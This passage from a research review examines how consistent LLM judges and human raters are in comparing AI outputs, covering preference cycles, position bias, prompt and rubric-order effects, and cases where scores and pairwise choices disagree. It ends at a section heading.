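Within a model family, larger judges are generally more consistent. Among Wang and colleagues' Llama judges, the share of inconsistent sets of four fell from 32.4% with 3 billion parameters to 7.2% with 70 billion. Brocai and Becker tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on two corpora, and the larger model had fewer inconsistent triples in all six comparisons.

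Across families the pattern is less reliable. GPT-4o was less consistent than Llama-3.1-70B in Wang and colleagues' tests. GPT-5-Chat scored higher on order violation than Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on both SAGE sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second of thirteen on both SAGE sets but last of three on long answers in Jahan and colleagues' tests. SAGE's score mostly counts flips, while Jahan and colleagues counted cycles, so a judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

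Training a model to reason may even make it a less consistent judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, had more than twice the violation rate of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B on sets of four. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics weakened its ability to judge. Pokharel and colleagues found that the same distilled model produced more cycles than an ordinary Llama of the same size on all four datasets of their housing and emergency cases. Both comparisons use the same small distilled model, so they are weak evidence about large reasoning models.

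The newest judges in these studies are GPT-5.4 mini and nano, which OpenAI released in 2026. Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles for either, but they found other kinds of inconsistent triples in 10% to 16% of cases. None of the studies covers a flagship model from 2026. Larger judges tend to be more consistent, which suggests that a flagship model would be more consistent on the same answers. But it would often compare outputs from other strong models, which are likely to be closer in quality.

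### Cycles between whole systems are rare

Leaderboards rank systems by their results over many prompts, so a cycle on one prompt matters only if it remains after averaging. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions to get a win rate for every pair of 20 chatbots. None of the 1,140 possible triples of chatbots was cyclic when the judge compared each pair of responses twice in each order.

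They then kept one of the four calls for each comparison, chosen at random. A cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Over 50 repetitions, the average soft deviation between systems was about a third higher than with balanced orders.

Xu and colleagues suggest that system-level cycles are rare because cycles on individual instructions are rare. Even in the worst of their four sets, only 23 of the 805 instructions were cyclic. Reversing one verdict in each would move a win rate by at most 2.9 points, so such cycles matter only when two systems are nearly tied. But this can only be part of the explanation, because systems can form a cycle even when no instruction is cyclic. Suppose the judge ranks the systems A, B, C on a third of instructions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C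 and C beats A, each on two thirds of instructions.

The absence of cycles in 1,140 triples therefore also suggests that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences did not vary across prompts in this way, at least for these chatbots. Their AlpacaEval win rates ranged from 5.8% to 57.5%, which left wide gaps between chatbots in many triples. A leaderboard with many systems of nearly equal strength would be a harder test.

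## How consistent are human raters of AI outputs?

Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether one person's preferences can form a cycle. Most of the experiments used gambles, but studies of people who judge AI outputs face the same problem of telling a real cycle from noise.

### The dispute over gambles

In 1969 Amos Tversky reported cyclic choices among five gambles in which larger cash prizes came with lower chances of winning. Eight people saw each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between, and had to pick one gamble every time. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it over the other more than half the time. He had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because a preliminary test suggested they were prone to cycles.

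His criterion, weak stochastic transitivity applied to one person, treats variation in that person's choices as random error around a fixed preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that people may want different things at different times. Their example is an academic who meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she taught that day. Her choices form a cycle when pooled across days, although her ranking is consistent on each day. A model judge's overall win rates can form a cycle in the same way when its ranking varies by prompt.

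Regenwetter and colleagues instead assume that every choice comes from a complete ranking, that the ranking can change from one choice to the next, and that people never make errors. This implies a condition called the triangle inequality:

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) - P(A beats C) ≤ 1

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 40% of the time. A ranks above C whenever they do, so A must beat C at least 40% of the time. A rate of exactly 40% would meet this minimum but fail weak stochastic transitivity.

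Six of Tversky's eight participants broke the triangle inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened, using three sets of gambles. One of them broke the inequality significantly, on two of the sets. The researchers also reanalysed more than 20 other studies and concluded that none gave unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals.

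Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, argues that the triangle inequality can reject transitive preferences and accept intransitive ones. Suppose someone always ranks A above B above C, but errs in 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. The observed rates are then 90%, 90% and 70%, which violate the inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues use these same rates as their example of a person whose rationality is in doubt. Now suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the reverse cycle a third of the time, and ranks A above B above C the rest of the time. All three rates are then 67%, which satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity.

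Birnbaum measures error directly by showing each pair twice in a short session and treating any reversal as a mistake. A person who errs on a fraction e of judgements will reverse on 2e(1 - e) of pairs, so reversals on 18% of pairs imply an error rate of 10%. A cycle is real if it appears in both passes more often than errors at that rate would produce.

His experiment used gambles that should produce cyclic choices in anyone who picks the option more likely to pay more. In one set, the colour of a marble decides the prize. The first gamble pays $15, $15 or $3, the second always pays $10, and the third pays $27, $5 or $5. The first pays more than the second on two of the three colours, the second pays more than the third on two, and the third pays more than the first on two.

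Twenty-two students made each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven had significant cyclic preferences, which made up an estimated 8% to 95% of their preference patterns. Three of the seven satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly, including one who chose in a cycle on all four sets of gambles throughout the last eight sessions.

| Test | Assumption about noise | Evidence of a cycle | People who showed one |
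|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky | Fixed preferences with random errors | Majority choices form a cycle | 1 of 8, after a later statistical correction |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | Rankings can change at every choice, with no errors | Choice rates break the triangle inequality | 1 of Tversky's 8, and 1 of 18 in the new experiment |
| Birnbaum | Preferences stay fixed within a session, and each pair has its own error rate | The cycle recurs more often than errors would produce | 7 of 22 |

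Birnbaum's results are good evidence that some people have stable cyclic preferences. But they provide little evidence of how common such preferences are, because he chose gambles that had already produced cycles in an earlier study. Even with these gambles, the most frequent pattern for 20 of the 22 students was an ordinary ranking.

### When people judge the same AI answers twice

In a comparable test on AI outputs, one person would compare every pair among several answers at least twice. No one appears to have published such a test. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models value items consistently and recommends running the same test on both people and models in future work.

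Existing datasets can't fill the gap. Jahan and colleagues tested model judges for cycles, but not the people whose judgements their dataset draws on. Most of the dataset consists of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, and they count one comment as preferred to another if it was written later and still has a higher score. These preferences can't form a cycle, because each comment has only one score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that even when raters compare answers directly, the published data may not reliably identify the raters. They suspect that stress during the work shifts raters' verdicts, but have no data to test this.

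The time required is probably one reason for the lack of evidence. Birnbaum's participants made 780 choices within two hours, or about one every nine seconds. The graduate students Feng and colleagues recruited for SAGE took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two similar AI answers. At that rate, comparing three answers in pairs, in both orders, would take one person about an hour, and doing so 30 times would take about 31 hours.

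The closest available evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on their personal details. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to these details and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

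The raters preferred the same answer as before in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This difference is in the expected direction, but with such a small sample it could be due to chance. The overall rate is also uncertain by at least 10 percentage points either way.

The implications for cycles depend on why people changed their verdicts. Suppose each person has a fixed ranking and every change is a random slip. Ignoring ties, Birnbaum's formula then gives an error rate of 20%, since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Someone with that error rate who judged each pair in a set of three answers once would produce a cycle in 16% of such sets. In 12.8% they would slip only when comparing the best answer with the worst, and in 3.2% they would slip only on the other two pairs.

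That is far more than the 1% to 4% Gupta and Kumar found for most model judges, although they used different texts. But if people kept to one ranking on each day and changed it between the two days, the same 68% agreement would involve no cycles.

### Ratings of identical or similar items

More evidence exists on whether people repeat their own ratings. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person. They found 683 pairs in PRISM, a dataset of scores out of 100 for chatbot answers, and the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them (19.9%).

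In 44 of these 136 cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One rater scored the same polite chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, and in 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important.

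The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. If 547 pairs differ by less than 15 points, the other 136 (19.9%) would have to differ by an average of at least 59, yet the 44 identical ones average only 35. The paper also reports that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. An overall rate of 19.9% could still be correct if a few consistent raters contributed most of the pairs, but the true rate may also be higher.

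A change in rating doesn't necessarily mean a change in preference. Someone who scores every answer 20 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday is inconsistent by this measure, but would make the same pairwise choices on both days. Conversely, a shift of only 2 points can reverse a choice between two nearly equal answers. The 19.9% therefore can't be converted into a rate of reversed choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, without seeing any AI answer. They identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits.

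With only three pairs, the result depends heavily on whether the paired prompts are equivalent. One of the reactor prompts asks how to override the control systems, while the other asks for a plan to maximise power output, which a reader without technical knowledge might find less alarming. Both prompts in another pair ask how to reverse-engineer an app, but only one adds "without exploiting it". Some of the 16.7% may therefore reflect reasonable distinctions between the prompts.

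Four further pairs avoid this problem because one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of 392 cases, people rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. This is closer to a pairwise test because the two ratings put the prompts in the wrong order.

### Does inconsistency average out?

Random errors matter less when many people rate each item. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms is not random, because the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

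However, the link between consistency and severity could be partly an artifact. Someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 will give similar prompts similar ratings, and so appear consistent even without reading them closely. Removing inconsistent raters would then mostly remove lenient ones. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some majorities, particularly with few raters per prompt, so the 18.6% is hard to interpret without that comparison.

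A simpler explanation for all of these results is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and type of content, which they would not expect from careless mistakes alone.

The first reply rules out people who ignore the task entirely, but someone who passes every check can still lose concentration on a dull item such as a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute four of the 44 identical cases to confusion or careless reading. In one of these, a person scored an answer that merely repeated the prompt at 47 one time and 1 another.

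The second reply is weaker for PRISM than for PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues report that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, came from a lack of real preference. But they used the content to decide which inconsistencies to classify that way, so the result largely follows from their method. Overall, inattention probably explains some of the inconsistency, but the data can't show how much.

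### SAGE's human baseline

Inattention is less likely to explain inconsistency among the 20 graduate students in SAGE, who spent a long time on each comparison. They judged answers to 50 questions and saw every pair in both orders. The table compares them with three of the model judges, which judged answers to all 650 questions. The last column shows the order violation left on the hard set after subtracting the minimum that conflicting pairs require.

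| Judge | Conflicting pairs, easy set | Conflicting pairs, hard set | Remaining order violation, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 1.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 0.86 |

The students appear about as consistent as a good model judge, but the comparison is unfair to them. Each model judged both orders of a pair, while Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different students so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The students' verdicts could therefore conflict because two people had different tastes, even if each would have repeated their own verdict perfectly.

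Disagreement between people could easily account for all of the students' conflicts. Feng and colleagues cite two earlier chatbot datasets on which human raters agreed on 66% and 63% of comparisons, so they disagreed on 34% and 37%. The students' conflict rate on the hard set was 33.2%. Different tastes could also explain why the students' remaining order violation is nearly twice that of any of the 13 models, since pooling the verdicts of people who are each consistent can create cycles.

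Ties also affect measured consistency, because SAGE counts a tie in one order and a win in the other as a conflict. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare AI-generated research ideas, and found that two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Agreement can be much higher on other tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967. A correlation this high is easiest to reach when the responses vary widely in quality, and raters can still disagree about which of two similar responses is better.

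### Order effects and cycles in human votes

People's verdicts can also depend on the order of the options. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people who judged debates between AI systems picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The votes that Arena collects partway through chats favour the answer on the left.

The order effect may be larger when there are more than two options. In 2009, Stack Exchange began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it always came first, and that the advantage of first place grew with the number of answers. People wrote these answers, so the effect may differ in size for AI outputs.

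Arena's votes are the largest collection of human comparisons between AI systems, but researchers can't use them to tell whether an individual voter has cyclic preferences. Visitors ask their own questions (Chiang et al.), so a voter rarely compares each of three models with the other two, and almost never on the same prompt. Researchers can look for cycles only in the pooled results.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 early Arena conversations with 20 models and found a cycle among three weak ones: gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b. Its rankings otherwise mostly matched Arena's.

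Chance alone should produce a few such cycles. This dataset has 33,000 votes across 190 pairs of models, an average of about 174 votes per pair. With that many votes, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by at least 7 percentage points either way, which is enough to create a cycle among three models of similar strength. The 20 models form 1,140 triples in which this could happen. More votes could show whether a particular cycle is stable, but even a stable cycle could come from voters who are each perfectly consistent and have different tastes.

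## How often does a model judge reverse itself when order, wording or format changes?

In SAGE, the consistency benchmark by Feng and colleagues, model judges gave conflicting verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped on 7% to 28% of pairs if the answers came from models of clearly different ability, and on 25% to 57% if one model had written all the answers. Fewer studies have measured the effects of wording and format. They suggest that rewording the instructions can change the winner in a sizeable minority of close cases, and that a judge's scores for two answers are often inconsistent with its choice between them.

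### Swapping the two answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of whether model judges change their verdict when two answers swap positions. GPT-3.5 answered each of 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
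|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 1% |
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 75% | 0% |

If these flips were random, a judge would favour the second answer about as often as the first. GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 24 of its 28 flips, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 times. So even the most consistent of the three judges had a position bias, a tendency to favour answers in one position.

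A very high conflict rate is also evidence of position bias. A judge without one has the same chance of choosing A (a), choosing B (b) or calling a tie (t) in either order. If its verdicts are independent,

P(verdicts conflict) = 1 - (a² + b² + t²)

Even if position has no effect on a judge, random variation can make its verdicts conflict when the order of two outputs is swapped. Such conflicts are most frequent, at 67%, when the judge is equally likely to choose one output, choose the other or call a tie. For a judge that never calls a tie, the limit is 50%. In a preliminary test by Feng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B gave conflicting verdicts on 76% of 1,120 pairs, which is above the 67% limit, so position must have influenced it. The 13 judges in their main test all stayed below 67%, so random variation could account for many of their conflicting verdicts.

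Flip rates also depend on the kind of question. On SAGE's hard set, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave conflicting verdicts on 21% of pairs in mathematics and 59% in a category that tests whether answers follow precise instructions. GPT-5-Chat's figures were 29% and 57%. Mathematics may be easier to judge consistently because an answer is often either right or wrong. But Llama-3.1-8B had its highest flip rate in mathematics (65%), perhaps because it often couldn't tell which answers were right.

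The gap in quality between the two texts matters at least as much. Brocai and Becker tested judges on school reading passages and student essays that had human ratings, so they could sort pairs by the size of the gap. The table shows how often each judge kept its verdict after a swap, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (close) and the quarter with the largest (far).

| Judge | Passages, close | Passages, far | Essays, close | Essays, far |
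|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

Across all pairs, every judge except Gemma-3-4B kept 73% to 84% of its verdicts. Gemma-3-4B reversed itself on 91% of the close passage pairs, far more than noise could produce.

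Most flips occur between texts of similar quality, where the Bradley-Terry model also predicts them. More surprisingly, GPT-5.4-mini reversed itself on 16% of the essay pairs that human graders had placed furthest apart. The graders, whose scale had only six marks, may have misjudged some of these pairs, but the two essays are unlikely to have been equally good in all of them.

### Judges do not always favour the same position

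Brocai and Becker's findings contradict early results suggesting that model judges generally prefer whichever answer comes first. They report how often each judge's flips favoured the first text, which would be about 50% if the flips were pure noise.

| Judge | Flips favouring the first text, passages | Flips favouring the first text, essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97% | 3% |
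| Ministral-3-3B | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99% | 86% |

Four of the six judges favoured the first text when they compared passages and the second when they compared essays. They assessed passages for ease of understanding and essays for quality, so the experiment can't show whether the change of text or the change of question caused the reversal. A judge's position bias can therefore vary with the task. If a developer measured GPT-5.4-mini's bias on passages and subtracted it from verdicts on essays, the correction would increase the bias.

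Judges can also favour the same position to very different degrees. In *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), three judges compared news summaries in both orders. The table's last column converts the paper's estimates of position bias into the chance that a judge picks the first of two equally good summaries, excluding ties.

| Judge | Pairs where it chose the first summary both times | Pairs where it chose the second both times | Chance of picking the first of two equal summaries |
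|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 1% |

All three judges favoured the second summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably has a small bias, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively free of position bias. If the pairs were independent, an unbiased judge would produce a split as uneven as its 68 to 38 only about 1 time in 200. Claude Haiku 4.5's bias was so strong that its choice between two similar summaries depended almost entirely on their order. The judges had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so the biases may be larger or smaller in judges that write out their reasoning first.

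*The Coin Flip Judge?* appears to show the opposite for GPT-4o-mini, which preferred answer A on 21 of 29 questions. The paper attributes this to A's position, but GPT-4o-mini had written every answer labelled A, and the larger GPT-4o had written every answer labelled B. The paper reports that the order of the answers was randomised, yet it also defines A as the answer shown first. GPT-4o-mini could therefore have preferred its own style rather than the first position.

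### Why repeating the question does not reveal position bias

Checking a judge by asking it the same question several times can be misleading, as *MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The judge, a Gemini model, watched two short videos cut from the same long footage and chose the one that better conveyed a given message. A professional editor had made one video and Gemini 3 Pro the other.

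The judge preferred the professional's video 55.6% of the time when it came first, but only 20.2% of the time when it came second. Swapping the videos must therefore have changed at least 35.4% of verdicts, the difference between the two rates. When Ogata and colleagues repeated the test three times without changing the order, only 13% to 17% of verdicts differed between any two runs.

When the professional's video came first, the judge preferred it 55.6% of the time, close to the human raters' rate of about 57%. But the judge and the raters agreed on only 60% of individual pairs, compared with the roughly 51% expected by chance at those rates.

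The reason repetition fails is easiest to see in log-odds. Let d be the judge's underlying preference for A over B, and b the advantage of coming first. Then

log-odds that A wins when shown first = d + b

log-odds that A wins when shown second = d - b

Repeating the comparison with A first estimates d + b more precisely but cannot separate the two terms. A judge that slightly prefers A and has no position bias can produce the same verdicts as one that prefers B and has a strong bias towards the first answer. With results from both orders, the average of the two log-odds is d and half their difference is b, as Zhang and colleagues prove in slightly different notation.

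For the video judge, the log-odds are 0.225 with the professional's video first and -1.374 with it second, which gives d = -0.574 and b = 0.799. Without position bias, the judge would prefer the professional's video about 36% of the time, compared with 55.6% when that video comes first. Coming first is worth about 139 Elo points, enough to give the first of two equally good videos a 69% chance of winning. These figures are rough because the formulas describe a single pair and the win rates are averages over many pairs.

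High agreement between repeated runs therefore shows only that a judge's verdicts contain little random noise. It could even be a sign of strong position bias, since a judge that relies on position can choose consistently even between similar answers.

The video results need some caution because the paper's figures conflict. Its main table reports that Gemini 3 Pro beat the professional editors on 72.8% of pairs, counting a win only if it won the pair in both orders. That is impossible if it won just 44.4% of pairs when its video came second. The paper names three Gemini models as the judge in different places, so the two results may come from different judges.

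### Rewording the instructions

The labels on the answers can also affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt called the two chatbots Assistant A and Assistant B. When they changed the names, the share of pairs on which Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 24% to 56%. Claude-v1 also went from never favouring the second answer to favouring it more often than the first (29% against 11%). Much of its apparent position bias was apparently a preference for the name "Assistant A". Consistency changed little for GPT-4 (65% to 66%) and GPT-3.5 (46% to 51%).

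*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested the effect of changing the whole prompt. One prompt began by telling the judge that it was impartial. The other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged ten pairs of answers 20 times under both prompts, and the majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair.

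By the study's estimate, a majority of 20 verdicts matches the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so random noise alone might account for one or two of the five changes. The sample is also very small, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The comparison doesn't test wording alone, because step-by-step instructions may lead a judge to assess the answers differently. The result is still a useful warning because many developers would regard the two prompts as interchangeable.

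Feng and colleagues ran SAGE with several different prompts and found that its scores hardly changed, which seems to point to the opposite conclusion. They tested only one judge, Qwen3-4B, but the more important difference is that SAGE counts contradictions among verdicts that a judge gives under the same prompt. It does not check whether the judge would give the same verdicts under another prompt.

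Suppose a judge ranks six answers from shortest to longest under one prompt and from longest to shortest under another. Under each prompt, its verdict on every pair stays the same when the two answers are shown in the opposite order, and all its verdicts fit a single ranking. The judge would get a perfect SAGE score both times, even though changing the prompt reversed all 15 preferences.

Real judges are less extreme, but averaging has a similar effect. SAGE's conflict rate is an average over 9,750 pairs, so a judge could give conflicting verdicts on 39% of them under both prompts even if many of the conflicting pairs were different. When Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B ten times with the same prompt, the standard deviation of its overall conflict rate was only about 0.15 percentage points. An average over so many pairs should vary little, so this result is very weak evidence of how often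 any single verdict changed.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Rewording a prompt may change which answers a judge prefers while leaving its overall consistency almost unchanged. To measure the change in preferences, researchers would need to compare verdicts on each pair across prompts and check how many more of them change than when the same prompt is repeated.

### Reordering the marking scheme

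Many developers ask a judge to score each answer separately, using a rubric that describes what each score means. The judge then sees only one answer at a time, but the scores in the rubric are still listed in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, varied the order of the five possible scores in the prompt. They used ten arrangements in which every score appeared equally often in each position, so a judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time.

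When judging summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose whichever score came last 31% of the time and whichever came first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first score, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time.

Small shifts in scores can change which answer ranks first. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt by average score over the ten arrangements, and again by average score over ten runs with the scores in their normal order. The table shows how often the top answer differed.

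| Judge | MT-Bench | Vicuna-Bench | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15% | 29% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21% | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18% | 25% | 33% |

Ties probably explain part of this. The judges ran with randomness switched off, so ten runs in the normal order give nearly the same whole number each time, and two answers will often share the top score. If four answers each received a 3, 4 or 5 at random, at least two would tie for first place 56% of the time. Averaging over ten arrangements produces fractions that break most of these ties, so the top answer can change even though the judge never clearly preferred either of the tied answers.

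This would also explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no overall preference for any position, changed its top answer about as often as the more biased judges. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues instead suggest that a judge's scores for individual answers can vary with their order even when its average bias is small. Both explanations could be true. Either way, a developer who uses these scores to pick the best answer would often pick a different one after an apparently cosmetic change.

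When a single prompt asked for separate scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, a criterion's score usually also depended on its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The largest effect was in Qwen3.5-9B, whose average score for one criterion differed by 0.8 points on a five-point scale between that criterion's best and worst positions. Many competing answers differ by less than that, but if every answer gains or loses the same amount, their ranking stays the same, so these shifts alone do not show how many preferences would reverse.

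Layout had a smaller effect. Position bias was about 21% stronger when the prompt described the scores in running prose than when it listed them line by line. The bias also varied with the number of available scores, and for most judges it was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine. Gemma-3-27B's bias nearly doubled when the scale went from five options to nine.

### When scores and choices disagree

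A judge can give A a higher score than B and still choose B when it sees them together. Wang and colleagues tested this on 10,800 pairs. Each judge scored each answer out of five, then compared the pair in both orders. Scores and choices disagreed on 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 58.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled reasoning model that also had the most inconsistent verdicts in their transitivity tests.

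These published rates count every mismatch between the scores and the comparison, not just reversals of preference. Each method can favour A, favour B or give a tie, which makes nine combinations. Three of them agree, two are reversals, and in the other four one method gives a tie and the other picks a winner.

Rounding can easily produce such mismatches without any change of preference. Suppose a judge considers A worth 4.3 and B worth 3.7. Both round to 4, but a direct comparison would correctly favour A. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the whole-number score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. The conflict rate for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, so rounding accounted for roughly a quarter of its conflicts. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate barely changed, from 24.4% to 24.0%.

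Position flips also add to the measured disagreement between scores and choices. When the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, the pair is recorded as a tie. If the judge gave the two answers different scores, that tie counts as a disagreement, even though the conflict is between the judge's two pairwise verdicts.

Agreement is much lower when answers are similar. In SAGE's easy set, scores and choices matched on 46% to 78% of pairs. In the hard set, they matched on 29% to 42% for eleven of the thirteen judges. Picking A, B or a tie at random each time would give 33%, so the results for these eleven judges look close to chance.

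That comparison is probably too harsh. The hard-set answers are similar enough that a judge may give both answers in most pairs the same score and still find a small difference when it compares them directly. If scores tied on 65% of pairs and the judge always picked a winner in direct comparisons, the two methods could agree on at most 35% of pairs, even if the judge never reversed a preference. This assumes that SAGE, like Wang and colleagues, counts a tie under one method and a win under the other as a mismatch.

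The results by category fit this explanation. On the easy set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and choices matched on 72% to 80% of pairs in four of the five categories but on only 34% in safety. Several answers to a harmful request may all be refusals and earn the same score, while the judge still prefers one of them when comparing them directly. The benchmark's ranking of judges also changes with the measure. Llama-3.1-8B had the most position flips on the hard set but the third-highest agreement between scores and choices.

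*The Coin Flip Judge?* argues that direct comparison exaggerates differences in quality. Its two judges gave average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, yet they usually picked a winner in direct comparison. The paper calls these winners a sign of "spurious certainty", which is a reasonable description for questions on which the verdict kept changing.

About 30% of questions produced the same verdict in all 50 trials. This shows a stable preference, but it isn't evidence of a large gap in quality, because a judge can consistently prefer an answer that is only slightly better. A single score in this study was uncertain by about 1.2 points either way, so scoring each answer once could easily miss a difference of 0.2.

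### Allowing the judge to call a tie

A tie option can affect how often a judge reverses itself. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical. Without that option, the judges would have had to choose on some other basis, such as position, and might have reversed themselves on every such pair. Flip rates from studies that allow ties are therefore not directly comparable with those from studies that force a choice.

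Allowing ties removes conflicts on pairs that the judge consistently considers equal, but it can also create new ones when the judge calls a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other.

Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices also can't reveal how often a judge has no real preference. Suppose a judge picks A 60% of the time. It might prefer A in 60% of cases and B in the other 40%. Or it might prefer A in 6% of cases and B in 4%, consider the answers equal in the remaining 90%, and split those ties 60:40 when forced to choose. Both would produce the same 60:40 split overall, so collecting more verdicts would not distinguish them. In the researchers' simulation, the estimated rate of ties was still about 10 percentage points too low after 1,000 forced choices.

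A third answer in the prompt might also change a judge's preference between the first two, for instance by making one of them look unusually long. The experiments described here can't test for this, because the judge sees only one or two answers at a time.

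## What causes the cycles?

Most inconsistent triples in comparisons of AI answers involve at least one pair that the judge can barely separate. To explain how the judge decides these close pairs, researchers have proposed random error, ties, position bias, criteria that shift from pair to pair, and a mixture of several coherent orderings.

These explanations predict different results if a judge compares the same three answers many times, in both orders. The last column of the table gives the rates at which A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A.

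| Explanation | How a cycle arises | The three rates over many verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The judge has one ordering but sometimes slips | Never all above 50% |
| Ties and indecision | The judge can't separate two answers, so it guesses or calls a tie | Never all above 50% |
| Position bias | The place of an answer decides a close comparison | Never all above 50% |
| Shifting criteria | The judge compares different pairs on different grounds | Up to 100% each |
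| Mixed orderings | The judge's ranking varies from one verdict to the next | All can exceed 50%, but they average at most 67% |

Few studies of AI answers have repeated comparisons often enough to measure these rates, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Random error on close pairs

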